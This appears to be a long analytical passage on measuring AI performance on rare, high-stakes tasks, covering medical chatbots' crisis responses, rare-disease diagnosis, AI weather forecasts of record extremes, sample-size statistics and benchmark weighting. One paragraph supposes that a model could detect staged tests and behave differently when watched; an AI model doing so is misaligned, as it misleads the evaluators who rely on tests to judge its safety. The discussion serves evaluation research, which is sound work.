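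ChatGPT Health's crisis banner, which links to a US suicide helpline, can fail arbitrarily. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the system with the case of a 27-year-old who described suicidal thoughts and a possible method, and the banner appeared in all 16 answers. When they added normal blood test results to the same case, it appeared in none, although the advice on how soon to see a doctor didn't change. Across 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four. It was less likely to appear when the person had a method in mind, though a clinician would want roughly the opposite.

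*Large language models for late-life depression* compares performance on crises with a broader score for the same chatbots. Each gave 90 answers about depression in older people, of which 30 called for a crisis response:

| Chatbot | Acceptable advice on urgency | Complete crisis response |
|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| Gemini | 72.2% | 26.7% |
| Doubao | 61.1% | 13.3% |

As with breathing problems, the broader score predicts how the chatbots rank in a crisis but badly overstates how well they do. Part of the gap comes from the marking, because a response counts as complete only if it contains every element on a list, while advice on urgency has to get only one thing right. A human counsellor might also miss an element.

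Comparisons with people are scarce and old. *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a 2025 study by McBain and colleagues in which three chatbots rated possible replies to suicidal people in 24 situations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings matched experts' ratings more closely than those of trained mental health professionals usually do. GPT-4o did about as well as counsellors with master's degrees, and Gemini 1.5 Pro about as well as untrained school staff. Newer models have replaced all three, and rating a reply is easier than producing one at the right moment in a long conversation.

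*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of 11 studies from 2021 to 2025, found that older general-purpose chatbots were worst at judging intermediate risk. Testing only the most urgent cases would therefore have missed the main problem with those systems. The review also cites a test of commercial chatbot apps in which 48% never directed a suicidal user to emergency services.

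### Rare diseases

In the European Union, a disease counts as rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000. *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification* estimates that 3.5–5.9% of the world's population, or 263 to 446 million people, have a rare disease. An AI assistant that couldn't diagnose rare diseases would fail many patients, even if the same disease seldom came up twice.

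Most of these patients have one of a few hundred diseases, though. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, found that 149 diseases, about 4% of those they analysed, account for roughly 80% of patients. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, which uses the same database, reports that the 404 most common of its 3,728 diseases account for 98% of South Africa's rare-disease patients, while the 3,135 rarest account for about 0.4%.

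A test with one case of each disease would give those 3,135 diseases 84% of the weight, while a random sample of patients would give them almost none. The 0.4% is probably too low, because for most of the diseases the database counts only published cases or families, which leaves out undiagnosed people.

The strongest result for AI in this area comes from DeepRare, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. A language model runs the system. It searches medical literature and records of earlier patients, proposes diagnoses, then looks for evidence against them and starts again if none survives. In the comparison with people, five doctors with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases worked through 163 cases from a Shanghai hospital. They and DeepRare saw the same standardized list of symptoms for each patient,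 and the doctors could use search engines but not AI:

| | First diagnosis correct | Correct diagnosis among first five |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepRare | 64.4% | 78.5% |
| Doctors (average) | 54.6% | 65.6% |

The doctors could name fewer than five diseases when they felt confident, which may have lowered their score in the second column. They also had to work from a list without seeing the patient, whereas doctors normally get much of their information from an examination. Somebody also has to notice the symptoms before DeepRare can use them.

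DeepRare's accuracy varied widely by data source and type of disease. Its first diagnosis was correct in 57% of cases on average across the main test sets, but in 78% of cases in one set drawn from research papers and 29% of cases in patient records from a Boston hospital. Zhao and colleagues had expected published cases to be easier, since researchers tend to publish typical, well-documented ones. Accuracy also ranged from 66% for kidney and urinary diseases to 31% for lung diseases.

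Among diseases with ten or fewer cases in the test data, DeepRare reached more than 80% accuracy on 31.8%, compared with 23.5% for DeepSeek-V3, the language model it runs on by default. DeepRare, the better system overall, was therefore also better on diseases with few cases. These percentages can't be compared with the 57%, because they are shares of diseases rather than patients, and a disease with a single case can score only 0% or 100%.

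Language models working alone have done much worse than DeepRare. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, tested seven of them on 5,213 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases. The best model, o1-preview, ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases. Exomiser, an older and much narrower program that only matches a patient's symptoms against profiles of known diseases, did so in 35.5%.

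That comparison is already dated, because the models were from 2023 to early 2025 and their makers have replaced the leading ones. The Monarch Initiative developed both Exomiser and the disease catalogue that Reese and colleagues used for marking, so it would be good for an unconnected group to replicate the result. *DxDirector* reports similarly low figures for models of that period on 22,901 rare-disease cases, with 33% for o3-mini, 24% for GPT-4o and 36% for the best system, a small model built for diagnosis.

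Averages can also mislead when AI is compared with doctors. In *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases*, a program called PhenoBrain put the right disease first in 49% of cases, against 41% for 50 doctors. PhenoBrain led by 53% to 12% in kidney medicine but trailed by 20% to 53% in cardiology.

Such gaps arise partly from how a system is trained. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) found that training a model directly on worked examples improved its results on similar patients but often worsened its results on patients from other sources, including a rare-disease group from a different hospital. The model had probably memorized which symptoms went with which disease. A version trained to search for similar documented cases did better on the patients from other sources. This fits DeepRare's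 results and suggests that searching helps most when a model has had few relevant training examples.

### Difficult published cases

Microsoft's test of difficult diagnoses produced a much larger gap between AI and doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into games. The player, an AI or a doctor, starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests one step at a time. A language model with the full case file reveals only what the player has asked for. The player pays for every visit and test and can give only one final diagnosis.

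The MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor keeps a list of likely diseases, a second argues against the leading diagnosis, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---:|---:|
| 21 doctors (average) | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
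| Orchestrator with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The doctors saw only the 56 newest cases, while the table's AI figures cover all 304. This difference shouldn't have inflated the AI's scores relative to the doctors', because the AI did somewhat better on the newest cases than on the full set. Most of the newest cases also appeared after the models' training had ended, so memorized answers can't explain the result. OpenAI has since replaced both GPT-4o and o3.

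The doctors' 19.9% should be interpreted carefully, because all 21 were generalists and Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines or other outside help, partly because the answers are online. In practice, a family doctor would send many of these patients to a specialist. The rare-disease specialists in the DeepRare study, who could search, got 54.6% on their cases. The cases differ too much for a direct comparison, but the doctors' specialty and the resources they may use clearly matter a great deal. The best of the 21 scored only 41%, so the orchestrator would probably still beat most individual generalists by a wide margin.

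Unlike a typical benchmark, the study shows how the orchestrator does on hard cases but not how it does on average on everyday ones. None of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in every patient might do well on these cases but do harm in a clinic where most people have colds.

### Record-breaking weather

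Weather forecasting has much larger samples of rare events than medicine does. AI weather models show how a forecaster that is better on average can look worse on extremes, and why it can be hard to tell whether it really is worse. These models can only forecast the weather, so they don't show whether a general system would have the same trouble with extremes.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared 2020 forecasts from three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with those from a leading physics-based model, HRES. They counted a record whenever a place was hotter, colder or windier than it had been in the same calendar month of any year from 1979 to 2017. This gave 162,751 heat records alone, though one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places.

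The AI models were generally more accurate than HRES across all forecasts, with Pangu-Weather's temperature forecasts the main exception. But HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast range. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating beyond their training data.

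Two October 2026 papers dispute that conclusion. Their main objection is that developers trained the AI models to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasts close to the average of all possible outcomes.

Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C has the smallest expected squared error. It will be 3 degrees off either way, for a squared error of 9. A forecast of 42°C will be exactly right half the time and 6 degrees too high the other half, for an expected squared error of 18. The 39°C forecast therefore has half the expected squared error over all such days, but if we score only the days that break the record, the 42°C forecast is always right and the 39°C forecast is always 3 degrees too low.

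Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran another comparison on cases where the forecast itself had exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But critics point out that HRES produces one possible version of tomorrow's weather, while the AI models produce something like an average of many versions, which is bound to have milder extremes.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) tried to remove that difference by statistically recalibrating all the models' forecasts in the same way. GraphCast and FuXi then gave the most information about extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed between moderate extremes and record-breaking ones. So the AI forecasts apparently contained the warning signs, even though the temperatures they predicted were too mild.

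Newer AI models avoid the problem by producing dozens of possible forecasts. If 15 out of 50 exceed the record, the forecast chance of a record is 30%. Testers can grade this forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, where lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't. Because the score also includes days without a record, a forecaster can't do well by always predicting one.

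Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* to compare two probabilistic AI models with the physics-based equivalent over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 was 24% better than the physics-based model on the Brier score for record heat and 25% better on a related score for all temperatures. WeatherGen was 21% and 17% better. In this comparison, a model's average improvement was a fairly good guide to its improvement on record heat.

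The AI models were also less likely to miss a record completely. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than all of the physics model's forecasts, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. But the kind of statistical correction that weather services routinely apply reduced the physics model's figure to between 9% and 16%. The corrected physics forecasts still did worse on the Brier score.

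Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI models' forecasts of heat, cold and wind. All four beat the physics-based forecasts on heat and cold records, at ranges from two to ten days. Two days ahead, two of the models were about 19% worse than the physics model on wind overall, but 16% and 19% better on wind records. A tester who rejected those two models for their poor average would have lost better forecasts of extreme wind.

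A model can also score better on rare events overall without being better at predicting the ones that happen. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage on heat records two days ahead came from giving less probability to records that never happened. When a record did fall, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics model's. Fewer false alarms are valuable because people stop listening to a service that is often wrong, but a city deciding whether to open cooling centres may care more about the days when a record falls.

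Reconstructions of past weather can also differ on which records were broken. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard reconstructions for 2022, one with 622,799 heat records and the other with 795,818, and found that only 317,268 were in both. The AI models lost much of their advantage when the testers switched reconstructions. They came out ahead again when checked against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing the newer kind of model too.

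### When the average predicts the rare case

The comparisons that allow a ranking divide fairly evenly:

| Comparison | Did the better average go with better results on rare or critical cases? |
|---|---|
| Three chatbots on breathing problems | Yes |
| Three chatbots on late-life depression | Yes |
| DeepRare and its underlying language model | Yes |
| AI and physics ensembles on record heat | Yes, with some dependence on the reference data |
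| ChatGPT Health with and without test findings | No |
| Directly trained diagnostic models on new patients | Often no |
| Single AI and physics forecasts of weather records | No, until the testers recalibrated them |
| AI and physics ensembles on wind records | No, for two of the four AI models |

Some of the agreement could be luck. Three chatbots will come out in the same order on two unrelated measures one time in six.

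The two groups seem to differ in how their systems reach a higher average. A system can get better at the task itself, for example by searching records of similar patients, as DeepRare does, or by representing the full range of possible weather. That tends to help with rare cases too. A system can also rely more heavily on what usually happens. A forecast close to the average of all outcomes works well on most days, and most patients with reassuring test results are fine. But relying on what usually happens makes a system worse at forecasting record-breaking weather and at assessing a patient whose asthma is getting worse.

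In weather forecasting, this explanation follows from the mathematics of squared error, but it is only plausible for ChatGPT Health, since nobody has tested why the extra findings failed to help in emergencies. Testers could check by changing one finding at a time and seeing whether each reassuring result makes the advice less urgent than a doctor's.

Even a system that handles rare cases badly may do little harm if it has a safe way to fail. Roads probably produce an endless supply of odd situations, such as a mattress in the fast lane or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and sceptics have long argued that developers can therefore never prepare a driverless car for all of them. But driverless taxis already carry passengers in several American cities, and a car that doesn't understand what it sees can often slow down or stop.

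Suppose a car meets something it can't handle once every 10,000 miles, and stops safely 99% of the time. It will have one dangerous failure every million miles. Raising the rate of safe stops to 99.9% would reduce that to one every 10 million miles, even if the car got no better at handling unusual situations. But the car has to recognize that it can't handle a situation, and stopping can itself be dangerous, for example on a railway crossing. For a medical chatbot, the equivalent of stopping is to send the patient to a hospital or hand the conversation to a person. ChatGPT Health failed to do that in 28 of its 32 answers about the asthma attack.

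## How many trials it takes to measure performance on rare tasks

If one in 1,000 of a medical assistant's jobs is a crisis call, a clinic that checks 1,000 jobs at random has a 37% chance of finding none. A full year's 10,000 jobs contain only ten. If the assistant handles five of those ten well, its true success rate on crisis calls could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% confidence interval). The same 10,000 jobs measure the frequency-weighted total to within about 0.3 points either way, so a representative sample can measure a system's average performance precisely while leaving its performance on rare tasks very uncertain.

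### The rule of three

Suppose the assistant handles n crisis calls without a single failure. If its true failure rate is p and the calls are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 1%.

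The clinic therefore needs its assistant to handle about 300 crisis calls without a mistake to show that it mishandles fewer than 1% of them. Only one job in 1,000 is a crisis call, so the clinic would have to draw about 300,000 jobs at random, or thirty years of work.

It takes far fewer calls to detect a bad system. An assistant that fails half its crisis calls has a 1 in 1,024 chance of handling ten in a row without a failure. But good systems often fail the test too. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well under the limit, has only a 22% chance of handling 300 calls without a failure. After one failure, the clinic would need about 475 calls in total, with no other failures, to support the same claim.

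The rule also assumes independent trials. If a tester runs 30 variants of each of ten scripts, and variants of the same script always turn out alike, the 300 runs give no more information than ten. Ten successes rule out only failure rates above 26%. The ChatGPT Health test had this problem, since its 64 emergency answers came from two scenarios.

Some statisticians object that 3/n is too pessimistic to use as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the trial results with whatever else is known. Suppose earlier versions of the assistant lead a tester to expect a 2% failure rate, with as much confidence as 2 failures in 100 trials would justify. After 300 trials without a failure, the best estimate is 2 ÷ (100 + 300), or 0.5%.

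*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism also compounds when people combine several upper limits. If an assistant passes all 300 trials of each of ten equally weighted task types, averaging the ten limits gives a limit of 1% on the average failure rate, while pooling the 3,000 trials gives about 0.1%.

### Miles for a driverless car

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves:

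| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Rate lower than human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row uses the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone couldn't show that the cars were safe before they went on sale, and suggested adding simulations, targeted tests and pilot schemes. Driverless taxis now accumulate miles by carrying passengers, but the public has to start taking the risk before that evidence exists.

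The third row matters most for judging generality, because most definitions compare AI with people. Its formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (λ₀ − λ))²

where λ₀ is the human failure rate and λ is the system's. The 1.645 gives 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If trained staff mishandle 2% of crisis calls and the assistant mishandles 1.6%, showing that the assistant is better takes about 6,200 calls. Even that assumes the clinic already knows the staff's rate exactly.

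### Sampling rare tasks on purpose

A tester can stage 300 crisis calls instead of waiting thirty years for them. The extra calls don't distort the total if the tester scores each task type separately and puts the scores into the usual weighted sum. Statisticians call this a stratified estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of its random error, is

√(w₁²s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + w₂²s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ + …)

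where w₁ is the first type's weight, s₁ is its success rate, n₁ is its number of trials, and so on.

For a fixed total number of trials, the standard error is lowest when each task type's share is proportional to w√(s(1 − s)), where w is the type's weight and s is the system's success rate on it. Adding one trial to a type that already has n reduces the squared error by about w²s(1 − s)/n², and the best division makes this reduction equal for every type. So types get more trials if they are heavily weighted or if the system is inconsistent on them. If some trials cost more than others, the tester also divides each share by the square root of the cost per trial, so a type that costs 25 times as much per trial as another with the same weight and success rate gets a fifth as many trials.

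For the medical assistant, the best way to divide 1,000 trials depends heavily on the weights. The last two columns compare the standard error under that division with the error when the trials follow the clinic's usual mix of 700 letters, 290 common complaints, nine unfamiliar diagnoses and one crisis call:

| Rule for the weights | Letters | Common complaints | Unfamiliar diagnoses | Crisis calls | Error, best division | Error, usual mix |
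|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Frequency | 506 | 459 | 32 | 4 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Equal by type | 76 | 167 | 375 | 382 | 1.0 points | 13 points |
| Loss × frequency | 2 | 21 | 146 | 830 | 1.5 points | 40 points |

(Rounding makes some rows differ slightly from 1,000.)

A designer who weights tasks by frequency needs only four crisis calls, because crisis calls count for 0.1% of the total score and even a large error in measuring them barely changes it. A designer who gives crisis calls a quarter or most of the weight needs hundreds.

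The tester has to guess the success rates in advance, usually from a small pilot. If every crisis call in the pilot succeeds, the formula gives crisis calls no further trials, which would be a serious mistake. The tester can avoid this by assuming a 50% success rate until there is good evidence of a higher one.

### Trials for a pass mark

Testing whether an AI meets the pass mark for a task type requires enough trials of that type, whatever its weight. Showing at least 99% success on crisis calls takes about 300 trials without a failure, compared with about 30 for 90% and 3,000 for 99.9%.

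Requiring zero failures across many task types can reject most good systems. A system that fails 0.1% of the time has a 74% chance of passing 300 trials of one type, but only a 5% chance of doing so on all of ten types. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer. With 1,000 trials per type, a tester can allow four failures and still be 95% confident that the failure rate for that type is below 1%. The same system would then have about a 96% chance of passing on all ten types.

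Marking errors matter more in long tests. A perfect assistant would have only a 12% chance of a clean record over 300 calls if it were marked by the panel of three examiners described earlier, which wrongly fails 0.7% of good work. Someone would have to re-examine every reported failure and check a sample of the passes for dangerous mistakes the panel missed.

### What staged cases can miss

More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct for staged calls that are easier than real ones. A scripted caller may give all the relevant facts in order, while a real one may change the subject, contradict themselves or stop replying. The clinic can compare its staged results with graded real calls. With ten real calls a year, it would probably detect a fall from 95% success on staged calls to 50% on real ones, but not a fall to 85%.

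The mix of staged calls can also skew the result. Suppose the assistant handles every open request for help well but only 40% of veiled ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives a score of 70%, but if nine in ten real callers are open about the danger, the right figure is 94%. Reweighting fixes this only if the tester knows how common veiled requests are, and those are the requests that people reviewing records are most likely to miss.

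An AI model may also detect a test and behave differently. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A model could learn something similar without anyone intending it, if its training rewarded caution in conversations that looked like tests. Hiding staged calls among ordinary requests, as the mammogram study hid its cancer cases, makes them harder to detect, unless their wording reveals that they are staged.

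Testers can't stage a situation that nobody has imagined. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about AI models in general, which may have too many possible inputs to search for every catastrophic failure. Testers can still estimate how often new situations will arise. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method that divides the number of kinds of situation seen exactly once by the total number of cases. If 40 kinds of crisis each appear only once in 2,000 recorded calls, the estimate is that about 2% of future calls will be of a kind not in the records. This estimate depends on how finely the tester sorts the calls, and it doesn't measure how well the assistant would handle the new ones.

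### Forecasting failures from smaller samples

Researchers have begun to estimate the rates of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that much of this work builds on. For each test query, Jones and colleagues record whether the model's answer was harmful and also measure the probability of a harmful answer, which can be informative even when it is tiny. They then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest queries and extend the trend.

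Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has one chance in 10⁸ of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one chance in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, and if it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest in 10,000 will have one chance in 100, and the riskiest in 100,000 will have one in ten. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a straight line to the ten highest risk scores, where the score for a probability p is −log(−log p).

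In one study that used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the study's tests of the single riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Such forecasts are accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely to appear after release, but not to enforce a pass mark, because if a forecast of 0.5% could be wrong by a factor of ten, the true value could be anywhere from 0.05% to 5%.

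Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is cheap to calculate. Estimating the chance of any harmful answer normally takes many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then reweighting:

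estimated risk = average of (probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model) × (1 if the answer is harmful, 0 if not)

A harmful answer that the altered model gives 200 times as often as the original counts as 1/200 of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching results, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000.

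Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer, and a paraphrase raised it to 28%. A tester who uses only one script for each kind of crisis could therefore badly misjudge how a model handles that kind, however many times they run the script.

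The newest method, from Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, extrapolates instead of relying only on reweighting. They compare a model before and after training that makes a failure rarer. They reverse and exaggerate the effect of that training until failures are common, count them, and use the probabilities of the failed answers to extrapolate back. Each test used about 1,000 graded answers and a larger number of ungraded ones. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, and some of the failures occurred only a few times in 100,000 answers.

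In one coding task, reweighting the same answers gave an estimate 77 times too low, because the altered model never wrote the programs that caused the original model's failures. Extrapolation gave an estimate only 31% too high on that task, but about eight times too low on another. All the tests used short coding problems and versions of one fairly small model, Qwen3-8B. Both this method and Angell and colleagues' method need access to the model's internal workings or its full output probabilities, which a clinic buying an assistant usually wouldn't have.

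The best estimator also depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that their own method often did best on very small models when both errors counted about equally. When underestimates carried a much larger penalty, another method that tended to overestimate could do better. A tester might reasonably prefer that method for crisis calls, where missing a danger may lead to a death.

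Forecasts can still fail if the test lacks a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Anthropic's method to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested, in one example by a factor of about 60.

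Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risks follow the forecast line. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A gentler version cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. But they tested the trained models only on the kinds of prompts included in training, so these results are little help with a kind of crisis call that nobody has thought of.

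## How far the choice of weights changes the verdict

Changing the weights can change a system's total score, its rank among other systems, or the date at which AI crosses some threshold. It can change one of these verdicts without changing another.

### Level, rank and date

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) on ten abilities. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on every one, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead unless some weights are negative.

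GPT-5's level depends much more on the choice of weights. The next table shows its level when the weight of four academic abilities (general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning) is doubled, and when the weight of the three memory abilities is doubled instead. It also gives GPT-5's breadth, which is the weighted share of abilities on which the model reaches a chosen mark.

| | Equal weights | Academic abilities doubled | Memory abilities doubled |
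|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4's total | 27% | 32% | 25% |
| GPT-5's total | 57% | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-5's breadth, mark at 40% | 80% | 86% | 77% |
| GPT-5's breadth, mark at 50% | 50% | 64% | 38% |
| GPT-5's breadth, mark at 80% | 30% | 43% | 23% |

GPT-5 gets 36 of its 57 points from the academic abilities, so doubling the weight of those abilities gives it 93 points out of 140, or 66%. If the threshold for the total were 60%, GPT-5 would pass with those weights and fail with the other two sets. Moving just three percentage points of weight from memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, to mathematics, where it got full marks, would also be enough, because it raises the total to exactly 60%.

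The choice of pass mark can affect breadth more than the weights do. GPT-5 scored exactly 40% on three abilities, so lowering the pass mark from 50% to 40% raises its equally weighted breadth from 50% to 80%. If a system needs 60% breadth to count as general, the choice of weights changes the verdict only when the pass mark is 50%.

Majumdar proves that arbitrarily small changes in the task distribution can overturn a verdict that a system is AGI. With a weighted sum, this can happen only if the system's total is already at the threshold, because moving 1% of the weight changes the total by at most one point.

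The date when the total reaches 60% depends on how fast it is rising. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A straight line through their totals reaches 60% in early 2025 if the academic abilities count double, in late 2025 with equal weights, and in August 2026 if the memory abilities count double. Two models are far too few for a forecast, but in this calculation a 16-point disagreement about GPT-5's level becomes a 17-month disagreement about the date. If progress were twice as fast, the dates would differ by about half as many months.

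Requiring a pass mark on memory storage would make it impossible to project a date, because both models scored zero on it, so there is no trend to extend.

If the threshold for AGI is 100%, as Hendrycks and colleagues set it, the choice of weights doesn't change the date a system reaches it, provided every weight is above zero. This is because the system needs full marks on every ability. The weights affect only how close it seems to be before then.

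### When strengths go together

The choice of weights can change which of two systems ranks higher when neither is ahead on every task. How much this matters depends largely on whether systems that do well on one task tend to do well on the others.

Suppose a battery has two components, everyday tasks and crisis calls. The tester standardizes both, so that across the systems tested each has a mean of zero and the same spread. If the correlation between the components is r, the correlation between an equally weighted total and one with weights of w and 1 − w is

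√[(1 + r)/2 ÷ (w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)r)]

The middle column of the table compares weights of 50/50 and 80/20. The last column compares giving crisis calls 0.1% of the weight with giving them 80%, about the same range as in the medical example.

| Correlation between components | Totals weighted 50/50 and 80/20 | Crisis weight of 0.1% and 80% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
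| −0.5 | 0.69 | −0.28 |

If the scores are normally distributed, two totals with a correlation of 0.98 put about 6% of pairs of systems in opposite orders. The share rises to 17% at a correlation of 0.86 and 42% at 0.24, not far from the 50% expected of two unrelated rankings.

The statistician Samuel Wilks proved a general version of this result in 1938. As Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, summarizes it, when there are enough positively correlated components, almost any set of weights gives the same prediction. Wainer adds that equal weights usually lose little even when the components are unrelated. If there are two of them, and the ideal weight of each could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, using 0.5 for both loses about 4% of the variance on average. (That is twice the published figure, because the proof drops a factor of two.)

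*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports an attempt to predict the first-year grades of 90 graduate students from ten measures, such as aptitude scores and ratings by other students. Dawes and a colleague generated 10,000 sets of random weights, fixing only whether each measure should count for or against a student. Predictions from these weights had an average correlation of 0.51 with the real grades. Equal weights reached 0.60, while people who predicted the grades from the same information averaged 0.33.

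These results cover only the order of the systems and the relative distances between them. Standardizing the scores removes the information needed to tell whether a system has reached a fixed level, such as 60%. Two sets of weights can rank every system in the same order, yet all the systems can be above a threshold under one set and below it under the other.

### A common factor in AI benchmarks

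AI benchmarks mostly resemble the first row of the table. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting. The main analysis covers the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are economic, including GDPval and a test of banking workflows, and the rest cover areas such as science, coding and following instructions. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the economic benchmarks correlated with the other eight almost as strongly as with one another.

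Zhu then used factor analysis to look for fewer underlying dimensions. The standard test indicated only one. When Zhu extracted three anyway, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share.

Part of that dimension is progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Removing the trend with release date cut the first factor's share to 59.6%, although the drop could be due to chance. The three-factor version then grouped the economic benchmarks on one factor. Their loadings, which measure how closely a benchmark follows a factor, were 1.01 for Terminal-Bench 2.1, 0.84 for GDPval, 0.54 for the banking test and 0.50 for another test of tool use. But a harder set of terminal tasks (0.82) and a test of broad knowledge (0.69) also had high loadings on that factor, and Zhu counts neither as economic, so the grouping is weak evidence for a separate economic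 ability.

A single average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in scores on an economic benchmark, and three factors predicted 81%. So moving weight between the academic and economic benchmarks would usually change the ranking only slightly. The weights could matter more to a buyer choosing between models released in the same month, because part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones.

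*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), an earlier study, found much the same pattern in 156 models tested on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

In real data too, rankings can stay stable while levels change. Zhu also built a price index for AI services from benchmark scores. Removing benchmarks whose test material may have leaked into training left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

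### Whether rare, high-stakes tasks fit the pattern

Most factor studies leave out rare, high-stakes tasks. None of Zhu's twelve benchmarks tests how AI handles crisis calls or diagnoses rare diseases. A strong common factor among science questions, coding and office work does not establish that crisis handling shares it.

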